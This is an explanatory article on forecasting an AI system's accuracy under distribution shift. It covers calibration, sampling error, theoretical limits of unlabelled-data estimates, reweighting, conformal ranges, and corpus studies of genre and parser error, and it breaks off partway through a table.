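# Predicting which inputs a deployed AI system will handle poorly

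## What is being predicted, and how a prediction is scored

Performance prediction means estimating how well an AI system will do on inputs for which nobody has yet counted its errors. Developers usually measure a system on a test set, a collection of inputs whose right answers they know, and then release it to people who send it different inputs. These new inputs are plentiful, but finding the right answers for them takes time and money. Much of the research therefore concerns how well performance can be predicted from the inputs alone.

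Suppose a company uses a system to sort incoming messages by the department that should reply. The system scores 90% on its test set, where 80% of the messages are short billing questions, which it sorts with 95% accuracy, and 20% are long complaints, which it sorts with 70% accuracy (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90). The company then opens the service in a new region, where complaints make up 70% of the messages. If the system's accuracy on each type of message stays the same, its overall score will fall to 77.5% (0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 70 = 77.5).

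That forecast took one line of arithmetic, but it relied on someone having separated complaints from billing questions and measured both, and on complaints being no harder in the new region than in the old one. In practice, at least one of these conditions is usually in doubt. Public test sets also don't come with a mix of questions that matches anyone's real use. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, gave the questions in widely used language-model test sets different weights. Scores changed by as much as 10%, and models moved by as many as five ranks in a field of 14. They argue that no universally correct mix exists, because it depends on what each user wants the model for.

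### The problem in symbols

Write x for an input, y for its right answer and f for the model. The *input distribution* is the kinds of input a system receives and how often each occurs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, assume that the forecaster has the model f, some *source data* (pairs of x and y from the distribution on which the model's performance is already known) and some *target data* (inputs x from the new distribution, without their answers). The forecaster wants

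A = the probability that f(x) = y, for a pair (x, y) drawn from the target distribution.

The aim is to estimate the model's score without changing the model. Garg and colleagues prove that no method can do this in general without some assumption about how the source and target data differ.

A list of the groups of inputs that a system handles poorly is often more useful than a single overall accuracy. To define this list, we can split the target inputs into groups, write A(g) for the accuracy on group g, and include every group where A(g) is below some threshold, such as 80%. For the message sorter, the list includes complaints both before and after the move, while overall accuracy is below 80% only after the move.

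A system can also handle an input poorly by behaving in a way its operator does not want, for instance by producing abuse or dangerous instructions. The same formula covers these cases, with a different event in place of "f(x) = y". *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses the term "validity indicator" for any such measurable outcome, with correctness and safety as the clearest cases. One of its examples is a filter that estimates, before a model answers a prompt, whether the answer will break the provider's content policy, and rejects the prompt if so. Someone still has to decide what counts as a violation, and violations may be rare, which makes them hard to measure.

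### One input, a group, a whole dataset

A forecast can cover one input, a group of inputs, or a whole dataset. A forecast for one input, such as whether the system will sort a particular message correctly, lets an operator pass doubtful cases to a person. A forecast for a group shows where to collect more test data, and a forecast for a whole dataset helps the operator decide whether to deploy the system.

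Systems with the same average score can fail on quite different inputs. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes six imaginary self-driving cars that each succeed on 62.5% of journeys. One car's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is and another's on fog, so a passenger who knows the route or the weather can predict either quite well. Two others fail in patterns that no simple formula based on those two variables captures. *Towards More Fine-grained and Reliable NLP Performance Prediction* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a program that picks out names in text with an overall F1 of 90. (F1 combines the share of names found with the share of finds that are right.) When the names are grouped by length, the F1 scores are 93, 91, 89 and, for the longest names, 75. Some benchmarks use the score on the worst group as their main measure. *WILDS* (2020)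 includes 450,000 online comments and scores a detector of toxic comments by its lowest accuracy across 16 groups, which are defined by the demographic identities mentioned and whether the comment is toxic.

Averages are easier to predict than single outcomes. Suppose a forecaster knows that the system has a 0.7 chance of success on each of 1,000 inputs. The best forecast for any one input is 0.7, but the outcome is either 1 or 0, so the forecast is always off by 0.3 or 0.7. The average squared error, known as the Brier score, is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 for this perfect forecaster, compared with 0.25 for one who knows nothing and always answers 0.5. Over all 1,000 inputs, however, most of the errors cancel, and the share of successes will be within about three percentage points of 70% nineteen times in twenty.

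This cancelling reduces error from chance but not from bias. If the new inputs share a feature that lowers the true probability from 0.7 to 0.55 on all of them, the forecast for the whole dataset will be 15 points too high, and adding more inputs will not reduce that error. Such shared causes of failure seem to be common. Ailem and colleagues compared real test results with randomly shuffled ones and found, in each benchmark they studied, that models' successes and failures on different prompts were correlated more than chance would explain.

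### How the inputs can change

*Distribution shift* means any difference between source and target. The usual classification starts from the two ways to factor the probability of a pair, p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y), where the bar means "given". The everyday examples here come from *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*.

In *covariate shift*, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. For example, a program is trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons. The pictures look different, but the correct label for a cartoon of a cat is still "cat".

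In *label shift*, p(y) changes but p(x|y) does not. For example, influenza becomes more common in winter while its symptoms stay the same. This also changes p(y|x), because the same cough is now more likely to be caused by influenza.

In *concept shift*, p(y|x) changes because the right answer for the same input is different. Americans in different regions use different words for a soft drink, so a translation that is right in one state is odd in another.

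The message sorter's move changes the proportions of a mixture of groups. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this separately as sub-population shift, in which the source is a weighted sum of groups, Σ αᵢ pᵢ(x, y), and the target is the same groups with new weights, Σ βᵢ pᵢ(x, y). Here α is (0.8, 0.2) and β is (0.3, 0.7). When each message's group can be identified from the message itself, this is a mild case of covariate shift, and reweighting the old results gives the new score.

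The type of shift matters because unlabelled target data carry information only about p(x). A change in the mix of inputs shows up in these data, but concept shift, a change in p(y|x), may not. In the textbook's extreme case, the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight while the distribution of pictures stays the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest type for any learning method, for roughly this reason. Methods for estimating performance mostly assume that it does not occur, and *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) still describes an unchanged p(y|x) as the common assumption.

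Covariate shift is not always manageable either. Reweighting, the standard remedy, works only if the source contains some examples of every kind of input that occurs in the target. It therefore cannot fix the textbook example of cats and dogs, where the source has no cartoons to give more weight to.

### Embeddings and clusters

Somebody had to think of the category "complaints" before anyone could measure accuracy on it. When nobody has supplied categories, researchers often use an algorithm to find groups. They first convert each input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, typically hundreds or more, that a trained model computes from a text or an image so that inputs with similar meanings get similar lists. "My card was charged twice" and "I paid double" share no words, but their embeddings should be close together. A standard measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the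 two lists. A clustering algorithm then divides the inputs into groups, called *clusters*, without using human labels. The best-known method, k-means, places k centres, assigns each input to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. A cluster may not match any category a person would name, and inputs with similar meanings may not be equally difficult for the system. Ailem and colleagues found that similarity of meaning explains some of why prompts tend to succeed or fail together, but thought that the models' common failure points were the more likely source. A *slice* is a group on which the system does clearly worse than its average, whether a person or an algorithm defined the group.

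### Scoring the forecast

Suppose that two forecasters predict a system's accuracy on five new datasets, and somebody later labels the data and finds out the truth.

| Dataset | True accuracy (%) | Forecast A (%) | Forecast B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 95 | 87 |
| 2 | 85 | 93 | 88 |
| 3 | 80 | 91 | 78 |
| 4 | 75 | 89 | 77 |
| 5 | 70 | 87 | 71 |

*Correlation* measures how closely the forecasts rise and fall with the true scores along a straight line, with a maximum of 1. Forecast A has a correlation of exactly 1, and B has 0.95. *Root-mean-square error* is the square root of the average squared error, in the same units as the score. It is 11.8 points for A and 2.3 for B. An operator who won't run the system where it scores below 85% would run it on all five datasets if she relied on A, but would make the right decision on every dataset if she relied on B. Correlation is enough for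 someone who only wants to know which dataset to inspect first, but anyone with a threshold needs to know how large the errors are, and a paper that reports only correlation leaves that out.

Test scores can predict how models will rank on new data but still overestimate their accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), researchers built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. The models' ranking hardly changed, but their accuracy fell by 11% to 14%.

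Forecasts in the form of probabilities are usually tested for *calibration*, which means that among the inputs given a 0.9 chance of success, about 90% should succeed. To calculate the expected calibration error, one sorts the forecasts into bins, takes the gap between the average forecast and the actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. If 600 messages get 0.9 and 80% of them go well, while 400 get 0.6 and 60% go well, the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Well-calibrated forecasts are not necessarily useful. If the sorter succeeds on 90% of its original test set, a forecaster who gives every message in that set 0.9 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the messages the sorter will handle well from those it will handle poorly. Badly calibrated forecasts can also be useful. According to *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic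 Prediction* (2025), the probabilities that language models give for individual cases are typically badly calibrated, yet in many tasks the models are more accurate where those probabilities are more extreme, which is enough to decide when a model should abstain.

A careful forecaster gives a *performance range*, an interval meant to contain the true score with a stated probability. The range's *coverage* is how often it contains the true score. Width also matters, because a range from 0% to 100% always contains the score. Ye and colleagues tested such ranges for several forecasting methods and found all of them overconfident. In machine translation, LightGBM had the smallest root-mean-square error, at 2.39 points on BLEU (a measure of overlap with a reference translation), compared with 2.46 for XGBoost. But even the full spread of LightGBM's resampled forecasts contained the true score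 only 44% of the time, compared with 81% for XGBoost, so choosing by error alone would have picked the method with less reliable ranges.

Language models that forecast quantities themselves have a similar weakness. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 of them for ranges with 90% coverage, and the best reached 79.1%. Good overall coverage can also hide poor coverage in part of the data. If ranges cover 99% of cases in nine-tenths of the data and 59% in the remaining tenth, overall coverage is still 95%. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) therefore also reports coverage for the worst group.

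### How much a sample can tell

Even without any shift, a measured score is uncertain because the test set is a sample. For an accuracy a measured on n independent inputs, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/n), and the usual 95% interval is a plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With 80% accuracy:

- on 50 inputs, the standard error is 5.7 points and the interval runs from 68.9% to 91.1%;
- on 5,000 inputs, the standard error is 0.57 points and the interval runs from 78.9% to 81.1%.

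A hundred times the data makes the interval ten times narrower. The interval's width also limits how strictly one can judge a forecast. If the true rate is estimated at 80% from 50 labelled inputs, a forecast of 72% may have been right.

A confidence interval for accuracy applies to a particular population of inputs. *New Report* (February 2026), from NIST, the US standards institute, separates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for the second are wider because they account for the choice of questions. Neither kind of interval applies to a different population. For example, the message sorter's 90% accuracy on 5,000 test messages from the old region has an interval from 89.2% to 90.8%, but its accuracy in the new region is 77.5%.

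For small samples, the formula gives intervals that contain the true accuracy less often than they should. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small test sets with set true accuracies and found that at n = 100 the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which pulls the estimate slightly towards one half, or a Bayesian equivalent. For 40 right answers out of 50, the Wilson interval is 67.0% to 88.8%.

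Small samples are hard to avoid when forecasts are about groups, since a group that makes up 1% of a 5,000-item test set has 50 members. The problem is worse for rare misbehaviour. If a system does something unacceptable once in 10,000 inputs, a test on 5,000 has a 61% chance of finding no cases. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, wrongly suggesting that the rate is known exactly, while the Wilson interval still allows a rate of up to about one in 1,300.

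## What can be proved about forecasts from unlabelled data

More data reduces sampling error, but it does not help when the unlabelled inputs fit two very different accuracies equally well, which is usually the case without further assumptions.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a simpler message sorter sends every message to either billing or support. In the source data, half the messages ask for a refund, and billing handles refunds. The sorter gets all of these right and 80% of the rest, so its accuracy is 90%. A year later, the company collects a large batch of new, unlabelled messages. They look just like the old ones, and half still ask for a refund.

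Perhaps nothing else has changed, and the sorter is still right 90% of the time. Or perhaps the support desk has taken over refunds, but the sorter still sends refund requests to billing. It then gets all of those requests wrong, and its accuracy is 40%.

The forecaster has the same source data and the same new messages in both worlds, so any method she uses gives the same forecast F in both. Her error is |F − 90| in one world and |F − 40| in the other. These two errors add up to at least 50 points, so one of them is at least 25. A forecast of 65% is off by 25 points in both worlds, and any other forecast is further off in one of them. More unlabelled messages would not reduce this worst-case error, however many she collected. To do better, she needs some fact about the answers, such as a memo about the reorganisation or a few labelled messages.

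Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose a forecaster knows the source distribution p_s(x, y) and the target input distribution p_t(x) perfectly. She can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if exactly one p_t(y|x) is consistent with these distributions and her assumptions about the shift. If there is only one, she can compute the accuracy from it. For the other direction, suppose the labels are 0 and 1 and two candidates for p_t(y|x), P and Q, remain. A classifier can answer 0 wherever P makes label 1 more likely than Q does, and 1 wherever P makes it less likely. Its error is higher under P than under Q, so its accuracy has two possible values.

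Someone who knows p_t(y|x) can build the best possible classifier by picking the most probable label for each input. In this sense, forecasting accuracy is in general as hard as finding the optimal predictor. For example, if two sorters differ only in where they send refund requests, anyone who could forecast both accuracies would know which department now handles refunds. However, the theorem applies only to methods that must work for every classifier. For one particular classifier, the remaining candidates for p_t(y|x) may all imply the same accuracy, in which case the forecast is correct whichever candidate is true.

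Even a forecaster who has narrowed the possibilities to two familiar types of shift may be unable to determine a system's accuracy. Garg and colleagues show this with a mixture of two bell curves, but an example from a clinic uses simpler numbers. Suppose a program diagnoses influenza in every patient who coughs. In the source data, 10% of patients have influenza. Of those, 90% cough, as do 20% of the rest. Overall, 27% of patients cough, and the program is right for 81%. In the target data, 55% cough.

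- If influenza has spread and its symptoms are the same (label shift), half the patients must now have it, since 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 20 = 55. The program's accuracy is 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 80 = 85%.
- If other doctors have started to refer more coughing patients to the clinic (covariate shift), a coughing patient still has a one-in-three chance of influenza. The program's accuracy is about 63%.

The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so a method that is right about one is 22 points off about the other.

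Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, had already proved limits for a closely related problem. In domain adaptation, a learner gets labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs and has to produce a good classifier for the target. In addition to covariate shift, they considered the assumptions that the source and target inputs are similar and that some classifier in a given class does well on both source and target. If covariate shift and only one of these assumptions hold, success is not guaranteed, because for any learner and any sample sizes they can construct a target on which the learner's error is at least one half, with probability at least one half.

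One construction places the source inputs at odd-numbered points along a line and the target inputs at the even-numbered points between them. Every source point has label 0. The target points all have label 0 in one world and label 1 in the other. The two sets of inputs count as similar because they are finely interleaved. Covariate shift holds trivially because no input occurs in both sets. Any classifier's error rates on the target points in the two worlds add up to 100%. Forecasting fails too, since a classifier that always answers 0 is always right on the target points in one world and always wrong in the other.

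Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, object that in practice the true labels are never the worst case for a given classifier, because we would then see test accuracies of exactly 0%. That seems a fair reply to the interleaved points, but it is a weaker reply to the refund example, where an ordinary reorganisation caused the problem. Rosenfeld and Garg agree that no bound is possible without assumptions. They add that anyone who trusts an estimator because it did well in experiments is implicitly assuming that whatever made it work will hold next time. Some developers of estimators acknowledge this. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport*, assume covariate shift with unchanged label shares, and admit that their method rests mostly on heuristics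 and empirical observations.

### Reweighting under covariate shift

Write a(x) for the probability that the model is right on input x. Target accuracy is the average of a(x) over the target inputs. Under covariate shift a(x) is the same in source and target, so we can multiply and divide by p_s(x):

A = Σ p_t(x) · a(x) = Σ p_s(x) · w(x) · a(x), where w(x) = p_t(x) / p_s(x).

The right-hand side averages over source data, where the labels are known, and weights each example by w(x). The weight would be infinite for inputs that never occur in the source, such as the cartoons in the earlier example.

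This example reuses the first message sorter's figures, with news in place of billing questions and chat in place of complaints. The system gets 760 of 800 news texts (95%) and 140 of 200 chat texts (70%) right in the source data, and the target data is 30% news and 70% chat. Each news text has weight 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and each chat text has weight 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, so the forecast is (760 × 0.375 + 140 × 3.5)/1,000 = 77.5%, as before.

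Now suppose accuracy on chat has also fallen, to 50%. True accuracy is 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 50 = 63.5%. The forecast is still 77.5%, because it uses the old chat results, and nothing in the calculation signals the 14-point error.

Accuracy on chat could fall because the right answers changed, and no weighting can correct the forecast for that. It could also fall because the new chat texts contain more slang. Slang is visible in the inputs, so a forecaster who split chat into slangy and plain texts and weighted them separately might detect the change. But finer groups contain fewer labelled examples, which makes the forecast less precise. With 200 chat texts, and the target mix known exactly, the forecast of 77.5% has a standard error of 2.3 points. If the source had contained only 10 chat texts, the standard error would be about 10 points.

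In the extreme case, every text is its own group, and almost no text occurs in both source and target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that the covariate shift assumption then rules out practically nothing, because any labels are consistent with it. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions, the number of samples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. One remedy is to assume that similar inputs mostly have the same label, so that a text's label is evidence about the labels of similar texts. Another is to replace x with a summary of it, such as a category or an embedding. Garg and colleagues show that reweighting still works with a summary if it keeps everything in the input that is relevant to the label.

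Reweighting can also increase error. Ben-David and colleagues describe two tasks with the same source data and the same target inputs. Training on reweighted data cuts the target error from 100% to almost nothing in the first task, but raises it from almost nothing to nearly 100% in the second, where the target labels are flipped and the covariate shift assumption fails.

A forecaster who doesn't trust exact weights can still bound the error using an upper limit on them. Ben-David (2012) notes in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* that if no input is more than k times as common in the target as in the source, then under covariate shift the target error is at most k times the source error. In the news and chat example, k is 3.5 and the source error is 10%, so the target error is at most 35% and accuracy is at least 65%. That bound on accuracy is lower than the 77.5% forecast by reweighting,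 but it doesn't require knowing the new mix exactly. The guarantee fails if accuracy on chat drops to 50%, because overall accuracy is then 63.5%.

### A bound with a term that nobody can measure

The best-known bound in this field does not assume covariate shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove it for tasks with two labels. For every model in a given class,

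target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

The term ½d is the largest gap, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The last term, λ, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint model, h*, which is the model in the class with the lowest such sum.

The proof takes three steps.

1. On the target, the model's error is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which the model and h* disagree.
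2. By the definition of d, that disagreement rate is at most ½d higher on the target than on the source.
3. On the source, the model and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the model's source error, ½d, and the two errors of h*, which together make λ.

Unlabelled data are enough to estimate d, because checking whether two models disagree requires no labels. In practice, researchers train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and treat its success as a sign of divergence. The resulting bound is often very loose. In the news and chat example, chat rises from 20% to 70% of inputs, so if two models in the class disagree on all chat and no news, ½d is 50 points. The bound on the error is then 60% plus λ, whereas the reweighted forecast is 22.5%. The full theorem also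 adds a term for sampling error. For a fairly simple class of models (VC dimension 100, about the complexity of a linear classifier with 99 features) and 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each side, that term alone is 178 points at 95% confidence, which makes the bound useless.

The refund example shows why λ can't be computed from unlabelled target data. The inputs haven't changed, so d is zero, and the source error is 10% in both worlds. If support has taken over refunds, a model that sends a refund request to billing is wrong on the target, and one that sends it to support is wrong on the source. Half of all messages are refund requests, so λ is at least 50 points. If nothing has changed, λ may be close to zero. λ is the only term that differs between the two worlds, and computing it requires the target error of h*, which requires target labels.

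Ben-David and colleagues expect differences in labelling to be small in practice. This is plausible for their main examples, because a word that is a noun in news text is mostly still a noun in email. It is much less plausible when the right answer depends on a company's current policy.

### Bounds from models that disagree

The term d covers every pair of models in the class, but an operator cares about only one model. Rosenfeld and Garg use this to get a tighter bound. They define the disagreement discrepancy between two models as their rate of disagreement on the target minus their rate of disagreement on the source. If we treat the true labels as one more model, then by definition

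target error = source error + discrepancy between the model and the true labels.

Rosenfeld and Garg train a "critic" to stand in for the unknown true labels on the target. The critic learns to agree with the model on source inputs and to disagree with it as much as possible on target inputs. If the critic still disagrees little on the target, then the model would not do badly there under any simple labelling rule that fits the source data. Suppose the source error is 10%, and the critic disagrees with the model on 3% of source inputs and 25% of target inputs. The bound on the target error is 10 + (25 − 3) = 32%, plus an allowance for sampling, which is 4.8 points with 5,000 source inputs, 5,000 target inputs and 99% confidence.

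All this depends on the assumption that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, this is equivalent to assuming that the bound holds, which is why their title includes "(almost)". They defend the assumption on grounds of simplicity. The critics they use are linear functions of features that the model has already learned, and earlier experiments suggest that such functions can come close to the true labels even after a large shift.

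On 11 image datasets with several kinds of shift, the bound held in 98.9% of cases for models trained in the usual ways. Four existing estimators, including the thresholded-confidence method of Garg and colleagues, predicted an error at least as high as the true one in only 12% to 30% of cases. An estimator that missed equally often in both directions would do so in about half, so these four were clearly too optimistic. However, the bound was further from the true error, by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 7 to 11 for the estimators.

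As Rosenfeld and Garg expected, the bound did worse for models trained to make source and target inputs hard to tell apart in their features, holding in only 75% of cases. Such training also makes it harder for a critic to disagree with the model more often on target inputs than on source inputs. The bound would also fail on the refund example. When source and target inputs have the same distribution, any critic disagrees with the model equally often on both, so the bound stays near 10% while the true error may be 60%. The method assumes that each input has one right answer, which stays the same.

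### Conformal ranges

Conformal prediction uses past forecast errors to construct a range with guaranteed coverage. Suppose a forecaster has predicted a system's accuracy on n datasets and later learned the true accuracies. For a new dataset, the range is her forecast plus or minus the k-th smallest of her past absolute errors, and it contains the true accuracy with probability at least k/(n + 1).

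The guarantee requires the n + 1 datasets to be *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 errors, so the chance that it is among the k smallest is at least k/(n + 1). The ranges are valid even if the forecasts are poor, but they will be wide.

Forecast B in the earlier table of five datasets had errors of 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 points. Its largest error gives a range of ±3 points with coverage of at least 5/6, or 83%. Forecast A's range at the same coverage is ±17 points. Getting 90% coverage this way takes at least nine datasets.

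Forecast A also shows how exchangeability fails. Its errors were 5, 8, 11, 14 and 17 points, growing as the system's accuracy fell. If a sixth dataset is harder and the pattern continues, the error will be 20 points, which is outside the range. Deployment in a new country or hospital is often a move to harder data like this, rather than a random draw from past cases.

The same procedure works for single inputs, where the "range" is a set of possible answers guaranteed to contain the right one at a stated rate. Suppose a cut-off chosen on the source data gives sets that contain the right answer for 95% of news and 70% of chat. Coverage is then 90% on the source mix but 77.5% on the target mix. Weighted conformal prediction uses the weights w(x) from reweighting to choose the cut-off, which enlarges the sets until coverage on the target mix is back to 90%. This corrects for covariate shift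 if the weights are right, but not for changed answers. The 90% is still an average, so coverage on chat can be well below it.

### Recent theory

Theoretical work from 2026 has mostly changed which assumptions a forecaster needs, but some are still needed. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) allows the share of each label to change by a different amount in each group, as long as the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same within the group. The model's rates of false alarms and missed cases in each group are then the same as in the source data. A forecaster can work out the new label shares from unlabelled data and weight those rates by them to get each group's target error, as in the influenza example.

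*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) covers source data in which only some cases are labelled and those cases are not a random sample. For example, a bank learns whether someone repays a loan only if it grants the loan. The paper gives a formula for the target error when this selective labelling and covariate shift occur together, but notes that whether covariate shift holds cannot be tested directly from the data.

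An operator may want prediction sets with 90% coverage for each label separately, so that rare diagnoses are covered as reliably as common ones. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that no method without target labels can guarantee this with usefully small sets, unless it restricts how the labels may depend on the inputs. The proof again uses two targets with the same inputs. To keep its coverage in one, a method must add a label to many sets, and it makes the same additions in the other, where they are spurious.

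Labelling a few target inputs avoids much of this difficulty. Prediction-powered inference takes a forecast based on many unlabelled inputs and corrects it by its average error on a small labelled sample. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to labelled samples whose mix of inputs differs from that of the unlabelled data. The forecaster then also has to decide which population the estimate should describe. Suppose the forecaster who predicted 77.5% for news and chat then labels 200 randomly chosen target texts. On average, the correction brings her forecast down to the true 63.5%, with a standard error of 3.1 points, compared with 3.4 points if she used only the 200 labels.

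## Studies of sublanguage, genre and text similarity as predictors of error

The theorems so far concern worst cases and don't establish how predictable accuracy is when text changes in ordinary ways, such as from news reports to novels. Computational linguists have studied this by comparing *corpora*, large collections of text, to see whether measurable differences between them are associated with differences in a system's accuracy. Most of these studies use parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of sentences.

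### Sublanguages and closure

Some communities write about their subject in a restricted form of the language with its own vocabulary and grammar, which the linguist Zellig Harris called a sublanguage. Richard Kittredge and John Lehrberger developed the idea in the 1980s. Kittredge (1985) quotes a Canadian weather bulletin: "Rain occasionally mixed with sleet today changing to snow this evening." Sentences in these bulletins have no tensed verbs and very few articles, and Kittredge found standard English grammar of little use in describing them. Harris thought specialised texts were regular enough in content and structure for a special grammar to describe them, and that a program could use this grammar to extract facts. *Two biomedical sublanguages* describes two such grammars, one for patient reports and one for journal articles in molecular biology.

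If a sublanguage has a limited vocabulary, new words eventually stop appearing as more text is examined. This is called closure, and it can also occur in grammar, when new sentence patterns stop appearing. *Recognizing sublanguages in scientific journal articles through closure properties* (Temnikova and Cohen, 2013) describes an early test by McEnery and Wilson, who compared IBM technical manuals with Canadian parliamentary debates and with fiction, using 200,000 words of each. The number of distinct words levelled off in the manuals but kept growing in the other two collections.

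Clinical notes show the same effect. *Closure Properties of Bulgarian Clinical Text* (Temnikova, Nikolova and colleagues, 2013) compares 1,000 discharge summaries from an endocrinology hospital with a sample of general Bulgarian, each about 647,000 words long. In the summaries, new words almost stopped appearing a little before the 600,000th word. The summaries contained about 24,000 distinct words and the general sample about 85,000. The researchers also recorded each sentence as a sequence of word classes, such as noun or adjective. Each sequence occurred 3.4 times on average in the summaries, whereas almost every sentence in the general text had a unique sequence. Two-thirds of the sentences in the summaries had no verb, as in "Abdomen – soft, painless", compared with 11% in the general text.

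Closure is a matter of degree. Temnikova and Cohen counted words in journal articles on mouse genomics and abstracts on human blood cells. Vocabulary grew much more slowly in these texts than in general English, but it did not stop growing, and nearly every sentence still had its own pattern. They attribute the variety of patterns mainly to sentence length. Sentences in the scientific texts average about 22 words, twice as many as in the IBM manuals, and longer sentences can vary in more ways.

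Once a sublanguage has closed, a large test set contains nearly all the words that next month's notes will use, so a system's score on that set should predict its later performance better than a score on open-ended text would. This is an inference, because these studies counted words and patterns and did not measure any system's errors. The Bulgarian summaries also came from a single specialty, so a cardiology ward would probably need its own test set.

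Closure helps less when someone has tested a system only on general text. Verbless sentences are six times as common in the summaries as in the general sample, so reweighting would give each one in that sample a weight of six. But Temnikova and colleagues think most verbless sentences in the general sample are section headings and similar text, and a system could handle every heading correctly and still fail on "Abdomen – soft, painless".

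### Register, genre and domain

Sublanguages are narrow, so for broader comparisons, such as letters with news reports, linguists use the terms *register* and *genre*. Douglas Biber described registers by linguistic features that tend to occur together because they suit the situation of speaking or writing. Conversation, for example, has many contractions, questions and words like "I" and "you", while official reports have few of these and many more nouns. No single feature identifies a register, since a report may also contain a question, so Biber counted dozens of features in each text and used factor analysis to find sets of features whose frequencies rise and fall together.

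An automatic genre classifier uses similar counts. A developer collects texts that people have labelled by genre, turns each text into a list of feature frequencies, and trains a program to predict the label from the list. The developer then tests the program on texts left out of training.

Genre differs from *domain*, which in its narrower sense means subject matter. In *Introducing the Notion of 'Contrast' Features for Language Technology*, Santini, Danielsson and Jönsson (2019) give medicine as a domain that includes genres such as patient leaflets, prescriptions and academic articles. Academic articles also occur in many other domains. Santini and colleagues trained classifiers on a Swedish corpus to see which features distinguish genres and which distinguish domains. Using only the frequencies of 27 word classes, a classifier told scientific writing from fiction with an F-score of 0.99,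 where 1 is perfect, but scored 0.67 when separating two subject categories, hobbies and popular lore. When the classifier could use individual words, it scored 0.99 on the genres and 0.93 on the subjects. Word-class frequencies therefore seem to distinguish genres better than subjects, although the test covered only two subjects and "popular lore" is a vague category.

Genre is much harder to classify outside curated collections. Rehbein and Bildhauer (2017), in *Data point selection for genre-aware parsing*, cite work by Biber and Egbert in which a classifier correctly labelled fewer than half of unrestricted web documents. One reason is that researchers don't agree on what the genres are or where their boundaries lie. *How Universal is Genre in Universal Dependencies?* (2021) notes the same difficulty in a collection of annotated texts in 114 languages, where people mostly agree on a text's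 language but genre is less clear-cut.

Forecasts go wrong when they treat genre and domain as the same thing. Suppose a parser scores 90% on football reports and 80% on interviews with doctors. The drop could have been caused by the medical terms or by the questions and unfinished sentences of interviews. If the medical terms caused it, the parser will also do badly on medical reports, and a medical word list might help. If the interview style caused it, the parser will also do badly on interviews with footballers, and the word list will make no difference.

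### Predicting a parser's accuracy

*Automatic Prediction of Parser Accuracy* (Ravi, Knight and Soricut, 2008) describes a system that predicts how well a parser will do on new text, without using the correct analyses of that text. The parser was trained on 39,832 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Its F1 score, computed over grammatical phrases, was 91.13 on other *Journal* sentences but 86.34 on the Brown corpus, a mixed collection of American English that includes fiction and biography. Using the *Journal* score to predict the Brown score would therefore have given an estimate almost five points too high.

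Ravi and colleagues fitted a regression to predict the parser's score on a sentence from features of that sentence, using 1,308 *Journal* sentences with known scores. They tested it on 2,343 other *Journal* sentences. Predictions from sentence length alone had a correlation of 0.19 with the true scores, and predictions from the number of words absent from the training text had 0.11. *Perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the words of a text, had 0.10. Counts of the phrase types in the parser's output had 0.28. The best single feature, at 0.36, was agreement with a second parser, an idea that others later developed into a general way of estimating accuracy. A combination of seven features reached 0.42, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in scores between sentences.

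They also looked for individual words that distinguish well-parsed sentences from badly parsed ones. Counts of the 1,000 most informative words gave a correlation of 0.67 on the sentences they had picked the words from, higher than any other feature, but only 0.20 on new sentences.

Forecasts for blocks of sentences were more accurate, as one would expect from averaging. This table shows root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

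| Sentences per block | Correlation, *Journal* | Error, *Journal* | Error, Brown | Error, Brown, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 9.8 | 12.9 | 13.9 |
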